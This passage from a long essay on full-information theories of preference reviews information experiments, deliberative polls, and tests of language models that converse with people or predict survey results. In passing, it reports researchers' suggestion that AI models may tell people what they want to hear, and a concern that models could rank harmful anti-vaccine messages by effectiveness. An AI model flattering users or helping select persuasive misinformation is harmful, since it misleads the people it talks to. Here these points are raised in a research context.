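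Priming cannot easily explain these results, because both groups thought about women's pay and compared an official figure with their own guess. The design also equalizes other side effects of being informed, such as feeling surer of one's opinion. But it measures the effect of believing one figure rather than another, whereas someone deciding whether to publish a figure wants to know how it affects people who would otherwise have read nothing.

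### How long shifts last

Follow-up surveys show how quickly people lose what they learned. The table gives some of the results that Haaland and colleagues collected, expressed as learning rates. The learning rate is how far people's beliefs moved toward the new figure, as a fraction of the original distance.

| Subject of the belief | Learning rate at first | Learning rate later | Delay | Share remaining |
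|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (firms) | 0.66 | 0 | 6 months | 0% |
| Government debt relative to national income | 0.62 | 0.21 | 4 weeks | 34% |
| Chance of a recession | 0.32 | 0.13 | 2 weeks | 41% |
| Inflation (US households) | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2 months | 43% |
| House-price growth | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2 months | 72% |
| Cost of living in different cities | 0.88 | 0.75 | 5 weeks | 85% |

If beliefs faded at a constant rate, people would lose half of what they learned about the national debt in about two and a half weeks, and half of what they learned about the cost of living in about five months. The researchers tailored the cost-of-living figures to each person, which may have made them easier to remember.

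The effect of reading a fact can fade even when people remember the fact. Someone who read a recession forecast two weeks ago may have seen a newer one since, and should then have changed her mind again. But the ratio of debt to national income hardly changes in four weeks, so people who drifted back to their old estimates had probably forgotten the figure or never quite accepted it.

Ordinary people's forgetting does not matter for a full-information theory, because an ideally informed person would not forget. If a voter forgets the aid figure and goes back to wanting cuts, her second change of mind moves her away from the informed preference, but the first may still have moved her towards it. A shift is more suspicious if it disappears while the new belief remains, because the belief probably did not sustain it. Researchers therefore need to ask about both the belief and the preference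 in the follow-up.

The few experiments that have measured preferences again are encouraging. In Settele's disguised follow-up, about two weeks later, people who had seen $74 still wanted more government action than people who had seen $94. Most had probably taken two to four unrelated surveys in between. Only 1,105 people, 36 percent of those invited, took part, but the figure they had seen did not affect whether they returned. A longer delay would be a harder test, but even fewer people would come back.

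### True facts that mislead

Settele's two figures are both official, and many respondents would have moved in opposite directions depending on which they saw. The median guess was $81. If someone with that guess moves 0.65 of the way to the figure she reads, her guess falls to about $76.50 with the lower figure or rises to about $89.50 with the higher one. Suppose the best estimate from both surveys together is their simple average, $84. (It might not be, since one survey is larger and the other more recent.) Her original guess was $3 from this better-informed belief. Reading only one figure leaves her further from it, about $7.50 away if she reads the lower figure and about $5.50 away if she reads the higher one.

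Learning one relevant fact can move a person's preference further from the one she would hold if she knew all the relevant facts. Suppose a voter's support for aid is 5 out of 10, and four relevant facts would shift it by +2, −1, −1.5 and −0.5. The first might be that the aid budget is small, and the others might concern waste, corruption and failed projects. If the effects add up, her support after learning all four will be 4. A researcher who tells her only the first fact moves her support to 7, increasing its distance from that informed view from 1 point to 3.

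Let d be the shift that one fact causes and D the shift that all the relevant facts would cause together. The single fact brings a person closer to her fully informed view only if |D − d| < |D|, so D must have the same sign as d and be more than half as large. An experiment with one fact estimates the average of d but not D.

Choosing facts at random helps less than one might expect. Three of the four facts would bring this voter closer to 4, but her average distance from it after one randomly chosen fact would still be 1 point, because the first fact moves her so far away. Researchers also seldom choose at random, and often prefer a surprising fact because it will change beliefs more.

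Haaland and Roth's experiment shows how hard it can be to judge whether a selection is fair. They gave people evidence about the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when Cuban refugees arrived unexpectedly and increased Miami's low-skilled workforce by 20 percent. As a GiveWell blog post recounts, the economist David Card found that this had little effect on workers in Miami, but 25 years later George Borjas estimated that it had lowered the wages of men without a high school education by 10 to 30 percent. Clemens and Hunt (2017), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. People who read that the boatlift had done no harm became better informed if Card was right, but if Borjas was right, some of them moved away from the view they would have held with all the evidence, at least if they cared about those men's wages.

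Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, suggest a test for which claims can inform people. They count a claim as true when independent experts largely agree on it, though they admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary. By this standard, it is a fact that Texas allows the death penalty, but it is debatable whether the death penalty deters murder, so they would not call someone misinformed for believing that it does or that it doesn't. Claims about causes are more often debatable than simple descriptions. An experiment that gives people the aid figure therefore corrects a mistake, but one that gives them a single study of immigration and wages may only move them from one side of a debate towards the other.

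Correcting a false belief can also move someone's preference in the wrong direction. Luskin and Sood define people's authentic preferences as those they would have with unlimited information and unlimited opportunity and ability to process it, which is close to a full-information theory. They point out that people with false beliefs may arrive at their authentic preferences for the wrong reasons. For example, some Americans opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, because they wrongly believed that it set up "death panels". Some of them might have opposed it even with all the facts, because of their values. An experiment that corrected only this belief could have turned them into supporters, moving them away from their authentic preference.

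Across a population, some of these errors may cancel out. Luskin and Sood expect mere ignorance to distort the average relatively little, because some ignorant people will support a law they should oppose and others will do the reverse. But a popular falsehood is likely to push most of its believers the same way, so correcting it should usually improve the average even if the correction misleads some individuals. This conjecture is plausible, but they do not test it, and it is little help in finding one particular person's informed preference.

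### Trust and understanding

A voter who thinks the government invents its budget figures will not revise her beliefs much after reading one. Haaland and colleagues review several experiments suggesting that the source matters. People who read about ethnic discrimination changed their beliefs more when the information came from experts than when it came from ordinary people. In another experiment, people reminded of the government's inconsistency about the coronavirus were less willing to revise their estimates of how many would die.

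Even an ideally rational reader would distrust a source with a record of lying. But when a reader rejects a reliable source, the experiment has not given her the one-step idealization the researcher intended. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking people at the end how credible they found the information, or measuring how much they would pay for it. The researcher still cannot drop the doubters from the treatment group and compare the rest with the whole control group. People who trust official figures may differ from doubters in many other ways, and dropping the doubters would bring back the differences that random assignment removed.

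Even people who accept a figure may interpret it differently. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans small declines in unemployment and inflation, and mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. Respondents then said whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse, scored as 100, 50 and 0. When the question mentioned the party they opposed, they rated the same change in unemployment 9.5 points lower in one sample and 5.2 points lower in another. A 9.5-point drop is equivalent to 19 in every 100 people choosing the next worse answer. Some respondents may have understood the figures but been unwilling to credit the other party, so the result does not by itself prove misunderstanding.

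People can also read too much into a figure. Settele asked some respondents what women earn compared with men in the same company and the same job. The $74 and $94 figures do not answer this question, because they also reflect the different jobs that men and women do. Yet the difference between the figures affected respondents' answers to this question about as much as their answers to the others, and respondents mostly attributed the larger gap to discrimination. Discrimination may well contribute, but neither figure measures how much. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey describe similar inferences in experiments on hypothetical scenarios. If these extra inferences are wrong, a true fact may have introduced a new error while correcting an old one. Researchers can check for this by testing what people think the figure implies, as well as whether they remember it.

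### Means and ends

Even a shift that meets all these conditions may not change what a person ultimately wants. It may change only her instrumental preferences, which are for things as a means to something else, and leave her intrinsic preferences, which are for things for their own sake, as they were. The voter in the foreign-aid example wants a smaller aid budget because she thinks it will leave more money for schools and hospitals at home. When she learns how little aid costs, she sees that cutting it would free up little money and loses interest in the cut, but she still cares about schools and hospitals as much as before.

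Haaland and colleagues describe information experiments using standard economic theory, in which choices depend on preferences, beliefs and constraints, and information works by changing beliefs and perceived constraints. In these terms, when a survey records a new policy preference, the respondent has made a new choice but has the same underlying preferences.

In a simple model, a person's support for a policy is the sum of w × b over everything she cares about, where w is how much she cares about an end and b is how far she thinks the policy would advance it. A fact that changes b shifts her support by w × (change in b). Suppose two voters each lower their estimate of aid's share of the budget by 24 percentage points. If the first puts a weight of 0.1 on each point saved, her support for aid rises by 2.4 points, and if the second puts a weight of 0.01 on each, his rises by 0.24. The size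 of the shift is evidence about each voter's w, but the experiment doesn't show whether w would change with more knowledge or thought.

Beliefs about means explain some of Settele's results too. The wage figures had no effect on the average Republican's policy views. Many respondents, especially Republicans, doubted that the government could do much to raise women's relative pay, and they wanted little government action however large they thought the pay gap was. Such a person may still care a great deal about equal pay. Settele also calculated that differences in beliefs about the size of the gap explain at most 6 percent of the partisan difference in demand for specific policies. The rest could come from different ends or from other beliefs, including beliefs about what governments can do, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributes.

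Full-information theories are mainly about ends. Some of their best-known examples, such as the glass of bleach and Lonnie's craving for milk, involve mistakes about means, but almost any account of rational choice can explain those. Their distinctive claim is that better information and clearer thought would also improve what people want for its own sake. Brandt meant his cognitive psychotherapy to test intrinsic desires. A person might want fame for itself and stop wanting it once she vividly imagined living with it. Smith's utilitarian and contractualist seem to disagree about ends even after careful reflection, and learning a budget figure would not settle their disagreement.

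Experiments could come closer to testing this. A researcher might tell all participants what an aid programme costs and how many people it treats, then show a randomly chosen half of them an hour of film from one of its clinics. If the film changed their support but not their beliefs about costs and results, it would be more plausible that their ends had changed, although they might have been paying more attention to an end they already had. Most of the experiments described so far give people a statistic that bears on a policy, so they test the easier part of the theory.

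The easier part is still useful, because much of what people ask advisers about is instrumental. A patient with an infection wants to know which drug will cure it, and a family wants to know whether it can afford a house. Madajewicz and colleagues (2007), in a study that Haaland and colleagues review, found that many households switched from unsafe wells to safe ones after learning which contained arsenic. Helping those households didn't require working out what they valued most deeply. An adviser that could predict such changes accurately would be valuable even if it knew nothing about how people's ends would develop. It would be less help to a patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one, who may know all the medical facts and still not know which matters more to her.

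## Larger doses of information: statistical models and deliberative polls

The experiments described so far gave people one or a few facts in a few minutes, but a full-information theory is about someone who knows far more than that. To study larger amounts of information, some researchers use statistical models to compare people who already know a lot about politics with people who know little. This is cheap because the surveys already exist, but it depends on an assumption that is probably false. Other researchers run deliberative polls, in which they take a random sample of the public away for a weekend, brief them on both sides of several issues and let them argue. These polls are expensive, and they change so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them mattered.

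### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

In *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, Ahlstrom-Vij gives the example of Lucy, who wants harsh sentences because she believes they reduce crime. If she found out that they don't, she would stop wanting them. An experimenter would tell Lucy this. A statistician instead looks for people of Lucy's age, income, education and party who know more about politics than she does, and uses their average view to estimate what she would want if she knew as much.

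To do this for a whole electorate, the statistician needs a survey that includes a political knowledge quiz. Let K be a person's quiz score, from 0 (nothing right) to 1 (everything right), and let G be 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. She then fits an equation such as

support for aid = a + b × K + c × G + d × (K × G) + error

The term with d allows knowledge to matter more, or less, for graduates than for others. Suppose the best fit is a = 3, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 1. She then sets everyone's quiz score to 1, leaves their education unchanged and recalculates their support.

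| Group | Share of electorate | Average quiz score | Support now | Predicted support with a full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates | 70% | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Graduates | 30% | 0.7 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.49 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

On these invented figures, support for aid would be about 1.1 points higher in a fully informed public than in the actual one. Real studies use the same method but include many traits besides education.

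In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes his 1996 study "Uninformed Votes", which applied the method to the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He measured knowledge using interviewers' ratings of how well informed respondents seemed. People's actual choices fell about halfway between their estimated informed choices and coin tosses. The average voter's probability of supporting a given candidate differed from the informed estimate by about 10 percentage points. Many of these deviations cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

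In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Althaus extended the approach from votes to opinions about policy. He had earlier analyzed surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. Some political scientists regard such informed preferences as people's real interests. Althaus quotes Jane Mansbridge, who counts as part of perfect information even the hindsight people would have after living out the consequences of each choice. That is close to what Railton's A+ would know, and much more than a perfect score on a quiz requires.

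### Why informed people are a poor guide to what others would want

The method assumes that if Lucy knew as much as the informed people who resemble her, she would think as they do. But people don't acquire political knowledge at random. They may know more because they are curious, travel a lot, or have friends who talk about politics, and any of these could also affect what they want.

The non-graduates in the example show how large the error can be. Suppose one third of them are curious about other countries and score 0.8 on the quiz, while the rest score 0.2. Suppose also that curiosity itself raises support for aid by 0.9 points, whatever a person knows, and that going from no knowledge to a full score raises it by only 0.5. The curious then support aid by 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 points more than the rest. The statistician has no measure of curiosity, so she attributes the whole 1.2-point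 difference to the 0.6 difference in quiz scores. She concludes that going from no knowledge to a full score raises support by 1.2/0.6 = 2 points, which is the value of b in the equation and four times the true effect. She predicts that full information would raise the non-graduates' average from 3.8 to 5.0, when it would really raise it to 4.1.

A larger survey would make her estimate more precise but no less biased. Measuring curiosity would help, but she can never be sure she has measured everything relevant. Causation can also run the other way, since people who already care about aid have more reason to read about it. Analyses that correct for more of these differences often find effects only a quarter to half as large.

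Some of the results are also hard to interpret. *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson as pointing out that Althaus's informed public is more favourable to free markets and less favourable to government services, yet also more favourable to taxation. This combination might come from knowing more about public finance or from some unmeasured trait of the people who follow public finance, and a survey taken at one time cannot easily separate the two explanations.

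A general quiz may also miss the knowledge that matters. In the study that told Americans about foreign aid and crime, Gilens found that measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effects of these specific facts. Someone can name the Chief Justice and still believe that aid takes a quarter of the budget, and the statistician will count her opinion as informed. The facts also moved the most knowledgeable people most, so the people whose opinions are used to estimate everyone's informed preferences may be the most likely to change their minds if told the figure.

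### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and opportunity to consider an issue properly. The organizers teach Lucy about the issue and ask her again, whereas the statistician has to guess what she would want if she knew more.

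*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States travelled to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. An advisory committee with varied views had checked the briefing materials, which gave the best arguments for and against each proposal. Participants met in groups of about 13, agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Each session lasted 90 minutes.

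The organizers tried to limit the pressure to agree by holding no votes, collecting final answers in confidential questionnaires and training the moderators to hide their own opinions. Over 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided the parties at the start. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of a 0-to-10 scale, at least 15 percent of Republicans had chosen the other, and most members of each party who took a side leaned the same way as their party's most extreme members. By the end of the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were closer together on 22 of the 26. The table gives some of the results, where 10 means the strongest support.

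| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | −1.42 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 | −1.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 | −0.51 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | −1.28 |
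| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | −1.98 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.10 | 7.94 | 3.50 | 2.96 | +0.39 |

Many of these shifts are far larger than those a single fact usually produces. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent among Republicans, and support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 percent among Democrats. The parties often moved in the same direction, one further than the other, so a narrower gap doesn't mean that they moved toward each other.

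In the inequality experiment of Kuziemko and colleagues, facts and charts raised support for a higher minimum wage by 3.3 percentage points. In Dallas, by contrast, support for the proposed $15 minimum wage fell by 23 points among Democrats, some of whom worried about imposing one national policy on places with different conditions. The samples, years and proposals differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is what one would expect if a few facts on one side of a question can move people in the opposite direction from a fuller set of considerations.

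Opinions on repealing the estate tax hardly changed in either party, although the single fact about who pays it had a large effect in the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that the question in Dallas mentioned that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million, so participants already had the most important fact when they first answered.

### The control group and the follow-up

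A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and attended no discussions. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of people with no more than a high school education was 11 percentage points higher in the control group than among the participants, and that the control group was somewhat more conservative.

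The researchers compared changes in answers rather than final answers, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. For example, participating Democrats rated Republicans 13.1 points more warmly after the weekend on a scale from 0 to 100, while Democrats in the control group rated them 0.7 points less warmly, so the estimated effect is 13.1 + 0.7 = 13.8 points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the weekend. People willing to spend four days discussing politics with strangers might be more open to changing their minds than others, though the two groups had given similar answers at the start about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons.

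The control group also helps account for the fact that people who answer 0 or 10 can move in only one direction, so some will give a milder answer the second time even if nothing has happened to them. Participants who started at the extremes became milder on all 26 proposals, and their shift was still significant after Fishkin and colleagues subtracted the change in the control group. Across all their members, the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, relative to the control group.

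Ten months later, the researchers asked both groups the polarized questions again. They combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
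| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 questions | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants had become more liberal on immigration and more conservative on the economy, but most of both changes later disappeared, and their overall score showed no lasting effect compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. That aim is reasonable for a public consultation, but someone looking for an idealized preference would also want to know whether people drifted back because they forgot the arguments or because they heard better ones during the election campaign.

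Voting intentions did differ a year later. Shortly before the 2020 election, 59.5 percent of the remaining participants intended to vote for Biden and 31.3 percent for Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent in the control group. Part of this gap presumably existed from the start, because the participants were more liberal. To adjust for this, the researchers used the control group to predict votes from people's original characteristics and opinions. Participants with moderately liberal views were still more likely to choose Biden than predicted. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening" in which people followed the campaign more closely and came to think their opinions were worth hearing. If they are right, the weekend's longest-lasting effect came from changing how people engage with politics, and only indirectly from what they learned in Dallas.

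Later polls used the same method on narrower subjects. NORC, the survey organization that recruited the participants, describes a 2021 online poll on climate and energy on its page *America in One Room*. That poll had 962 participants, and a 2022 poll on democratic reform had 582. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reanalysed questions from these polls and found that the average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale. This is much smaller than most of the changes in the table of proposals, partly because those proposals divided the parties so sharply to begin with.

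### What a weekend bundles together

Participants in Dallas read briefings, heard experts disagree, defended their opinions aloud and ate their meals with people from the other party. A deliberative poll measures the combined effect of all this. If support for a proposal is 5 in the control group and 7 among participants, either the briefings or the discussions could account for the whole difference. It could also be that neither has any effect alone, and people reconsider only when they have read the arguments and then have to answer someone who disagrees. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need two more groups, one that only reads and one that only talks.

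A few studies have separated parts of the bundle. According to Fishkin and colleagues, when earlier polls gave some people only the information, those people's opinions changed little or not at all. In the experiments on foreign aid and the estate tax, by contrast, a single sentence changed people's views. The results may differ because that sentence supplied a fact that pointed one way, while a balanced briefing contains facts on both sides, whose effects can cancel out.

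The small groups allow another test, because organizers assign people to them randomly and some groups happen to contain more conservatives, for example, than others. *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* uses these differences to study how a group's composition changed its members' views on American fiscal policy. Older research suggests that discussion drives groups towards extremes. The paper's results did not fit that pattern and looked more like people persuading one another.

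Whether the total shift counts as idealization depends on which parts of the weekend produced it. In the sessions on immigration, participants talked about relatives and acquaintances who were in the country illegally. Lewis thought that imaginative acquaintance reveals what we value, so on his view these stories might be the most useful part of the weekend, but someone who wants preferences to respond to representative evidence might see them as a source of bias. If some Republicans softened their positions because they had come to like the people at their table, neither view would obviously count the change as an improvement.

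Even so, a deliberative poll gives people much more information than a single fact, so researchers can use it to check other methods against people who have actually learned something. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both the regression method and deliberative polling to the same respondents. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of prominent policy areas. This gives the regressions some support, although two methods can both show that knowledge matters and still differ on how far, or even in which direction, it would move a particular opinion. Deliberative polls could also serve as checkpoints for a long simulation of reflection.

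### Conversations with AI compared with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence the people who talk to them. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from the three America in One Room polls and from a 2023 forum on chatbots organized with Meta. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each for their opinions on one topic. Three quarters of them discussed that topic with one of six AI models from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other quarter, the control group, talked to a model about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterward, all participants gave their opinions again.

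For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the America in One Room questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the control group, so simply using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice is unlikely to explain the result. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects.

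The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations with AI, and the distance between the parties did not narrow. The rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the evidence that the conversations widen the spread of opinion is weak, but there is better evidence that they did not narrow it as the polls had.

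Averages can match even when individuals respond differently. Imagine two people whose support for a proposal is 3 and 7. After a deliberative poll they might be at 5 and 7, and after talking to an AI model at 3 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2 after the poll and grows to 6 after talking to the model. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, and would be perfect even if every conversation had exactly a tenth of the effect of a poll.

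The study measures how AI models influence real people. It didn't test whether the models could predict how those people's opinions would change, and skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other. A model could lead people through the main arguments and leave them roughly where a deliberative poll would, yet forecast their answers badly, while one that forecasts well could still flatter or mislead people in conversation. Researchers have tested prediction separately, in one case by having AI personas answer the America in One Room questions.

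Hewitt and colleagues are cautious about using deliberative polls as a standard. Experts still have to choose what goes into the briefings, and results go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model that moves people in the opposite direction from a poll might be giving them better information than the poll did, so the researchers recommend investigating large disagreements one by one. They do not propose training models to match the polls.

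### The arithmetic of testing combinations

A deliberative poll can't show what each ingredient contributes. Researchers could instead start with single facts and test them in combination, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Ten facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one. Detecting a typical effect requires 700 people per group, so testing every subset would take 716,800 people. If order matters as well, testing each of the 3,628,800 orders of all ten facts would take about 2.5 billion people.

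A design that needs far fewer people can estimate the average effect of each fact. The researcher tosses a coin for every person and every fact to decide whether that person reads it. With ten facts and 1,400 people, about 700 read any given fact and 700 do not, so every comparison uses all 1,400 people. Each comparison estimates a main effect, the effect of one fact averaged over whatever else people happened to read. If the effects of the facts simply add up, these ten estimates predict the result of showing any subset of the facts.

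The effect of learning several facts together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Learning that aid is cheap might raise someone's support for it by 2 points if she knows nothing else, but by only 0.5 if she also knows that officials steal much of it. The difference between these two effects, −1.5 points, is the interaction between the facts. To estimate it, the researcher has to divide the sample into four groups: people who read neither fact, only the first, only the second, or both.

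Let N be the total sample and σ the standard deviation of people's answers. A main effect compares two halves of the sample, while an interaction combines the averages of four quarters, so their standard errors are

main effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction requires four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size, or 5,600 instead of 1,400. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which is quite plausible, detecting it requires sixteen times as many, or 22,400.

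Ten facts also form 45 pairs, so a researcher who tested every pair at the usual 5 percent level would expect about two false discoveries even if no two facts interacted. Interactions among more facts are harder to detect, because each additional fact doubles the standard error of the estimated interaction. She would need about 367 million people, more than the population of the United States, to detect an interaction among all ten facts that was as large as a typical main effect.

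The simplest test of whether order matters compares people who read two facts in one order with people who read them in reverse. One such test takes about 1,400 people, and testing all 45 pairs would take 63,000 if each pair had its own sample. Even then, the tests would not show whether order matters over a longer sequence, where the seventh fact might change how people understand the first.

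## How well AI models predict average shifts

Testing every combination of ten facts on people would take more than 700,000 participants, while a language model can produce answers for all the combinations in an afternoon. The usefulness of those answers depends on how closely they match what people would have said. Researchers check this by having a model predict the results of completed experiments with human participants, then comparing its predictions with the actual results. In most of these tests, the models usually get the direction of a shift right but often get its size badly wrong.

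### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (*Nature*, 2026) ran one of the largest tests. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total. The original experimenters had preregistered all 70 studies, committing to a plan before they saw the data.

Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answer as a simulated sample of Americans in every condition of every experiment. They took the difference between the average answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. Errors common to both conditions cancel out, so if all the simulated respondents overstated their support for a policy by 2 points, the predicted effect would still be right.

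The predictions correlated strongly with the effects the experiments found. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation coefficient, r, of 0.85. An r of 1 means that predictions rise in a perfectly straight line with results, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The preprint covered 476 effects and 105,165 people, so its figures do not exactly describe the published analysis.

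Memory of published results can't explain GPT-4's success. Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time its training data ended, and the correlation remained high. In the preprint it was 0.90 for these studies, slightly higher than for the whole set. GPT-4's training data presumably still included many similar experiments, which should help it predict the effect of an ordinary survey treatment but might not help with an unusual one.

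The published study also found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people predicting the same results. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because averaging removes much of the error in individual guesses. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test on a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In an article about the *Nature* study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. People and the model evidently make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error.

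A megastudy tests many treatments at once, such as twenty messages that all encourage people to get a flu vaccine. GPT-4's correlations were lower on 15 megastudies, which contained 606 effects, but they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Part of the drop may be a matter of arithmetic. Messages written for the same purpose tend to have similar effects, so chance errors in measurement account for more of the differences between their results. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and each measured effect has a standard error of s, even a forecaster who knew every true effect could expect a correlation of only about

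τ / √(τ² + s²)

With τ = 4 points and s = 2, this is 0.89. With τ = 1 and s = 1, it is 0.71. The lower correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was worse at predicting the true effects in the megastudies. But people often want predictions to help them choose among similar messages, and the model would be less useful for that than the results for the 70 experiments suggest.

### The right order and the wrong size

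The correlations don't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, and Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated them. Bickley describes its predicted effects as about twice as big as the real ones. In the preprint, multiplying every prediction by about 0.56 worked best as a correction.

The invented figures below, in percentage points, show how overshoot can coexist with an almost perfect correlation.

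| Experiment | Actual effect | Predicted effect | Prediction × 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 10.1 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| E | −3 | −6 | −3.4 |
| Average size of error | | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the predictions and the actual effects is 0.996, but the predictions are off by 4 points on average. Always predicting "no change" would also have been off by 4 points on average. On the skill score, where predicting no change scores 0, the raw predictions score 0.22 and the corrected ones score 0.99.

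The same calculation is possible from summary figures. Let b be the multiplier that makes the predictions most accurate. If the predictions and the effects both average about zero, as they roughly would if it were arbitrary which answer to each question counted as positive, then

skill before correction = (r²/b²) × (2b − 1)

skill after correction = r²

With the preprint's r of 0.85 and b of 0.56, the skill is about 0.28 before rescaling and 0.72 after. If b were exactly 0.5, the raw predictions would be no better than predicting no change, however high the correlation. GPT-4 can therefore rank treatments, but anyone who needs to know how far a fact would move people has to rescale its predictions first.

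Personas that are too alike may be one cause of overshoot. Real voters range from firm supporters of cutting aid to firm opponents, and a fact changes only the answers of those near the middle. If a model makes most of its personas mild supporters of cuts, one fact may turn them all into opponents.

A single multiplier corrects the average overshoot but may be wrong for any particular subject. If the right multiplier is 0.8 for predictions about foreign aid and 0.3 for predictions about immigration, multiplying both by 0.56 makes the foreign aid predictions too small and leaves the immigration predictions too large. Finding the right multiplier for a subject requires experiments on that subject.

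### How much of the evidence concerns facts

Only experiments that give people facts test one-step idealization. Survey experimenters often vary something else, such as whether a question presents a tax as paying for schools or as taking people's earnings, or what respondents think about just before they answer. The overall results for the 70 experiments pool all 469 effects, whatever the experiment varied, so the overall correlation could be high even if GPT-4 predicted the effects of facts poorly. Suppose 100 of the effects came from giving people facts, and GPT-4's predictions for these were uncorrelated with the results. If its predictions for the other 369 correlated with the results at 0.9, and both sets of effects varied equally around zero, the overall correlation would still be about 0.7.

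Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They were concerned that someone could use a model to pick the most effective of several harmful messages, even if the model refused to write one. The same ability limits what we can conclude about idealized preferences from the main result. A misleading post can shift preferences as predictably as a true fact, and a model may predict both shifts without distinguishing which one leaves people better informed.

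Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, studied experiments in which some treatments conveyed facts. Their main data came from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in a test of 11 ways to change climate beliefs and behaviour. One was to tell people that scientists agree about climate change. Li and Ji gave each participant's profile to three small models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and had them predict that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and an environmentally friendly action, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

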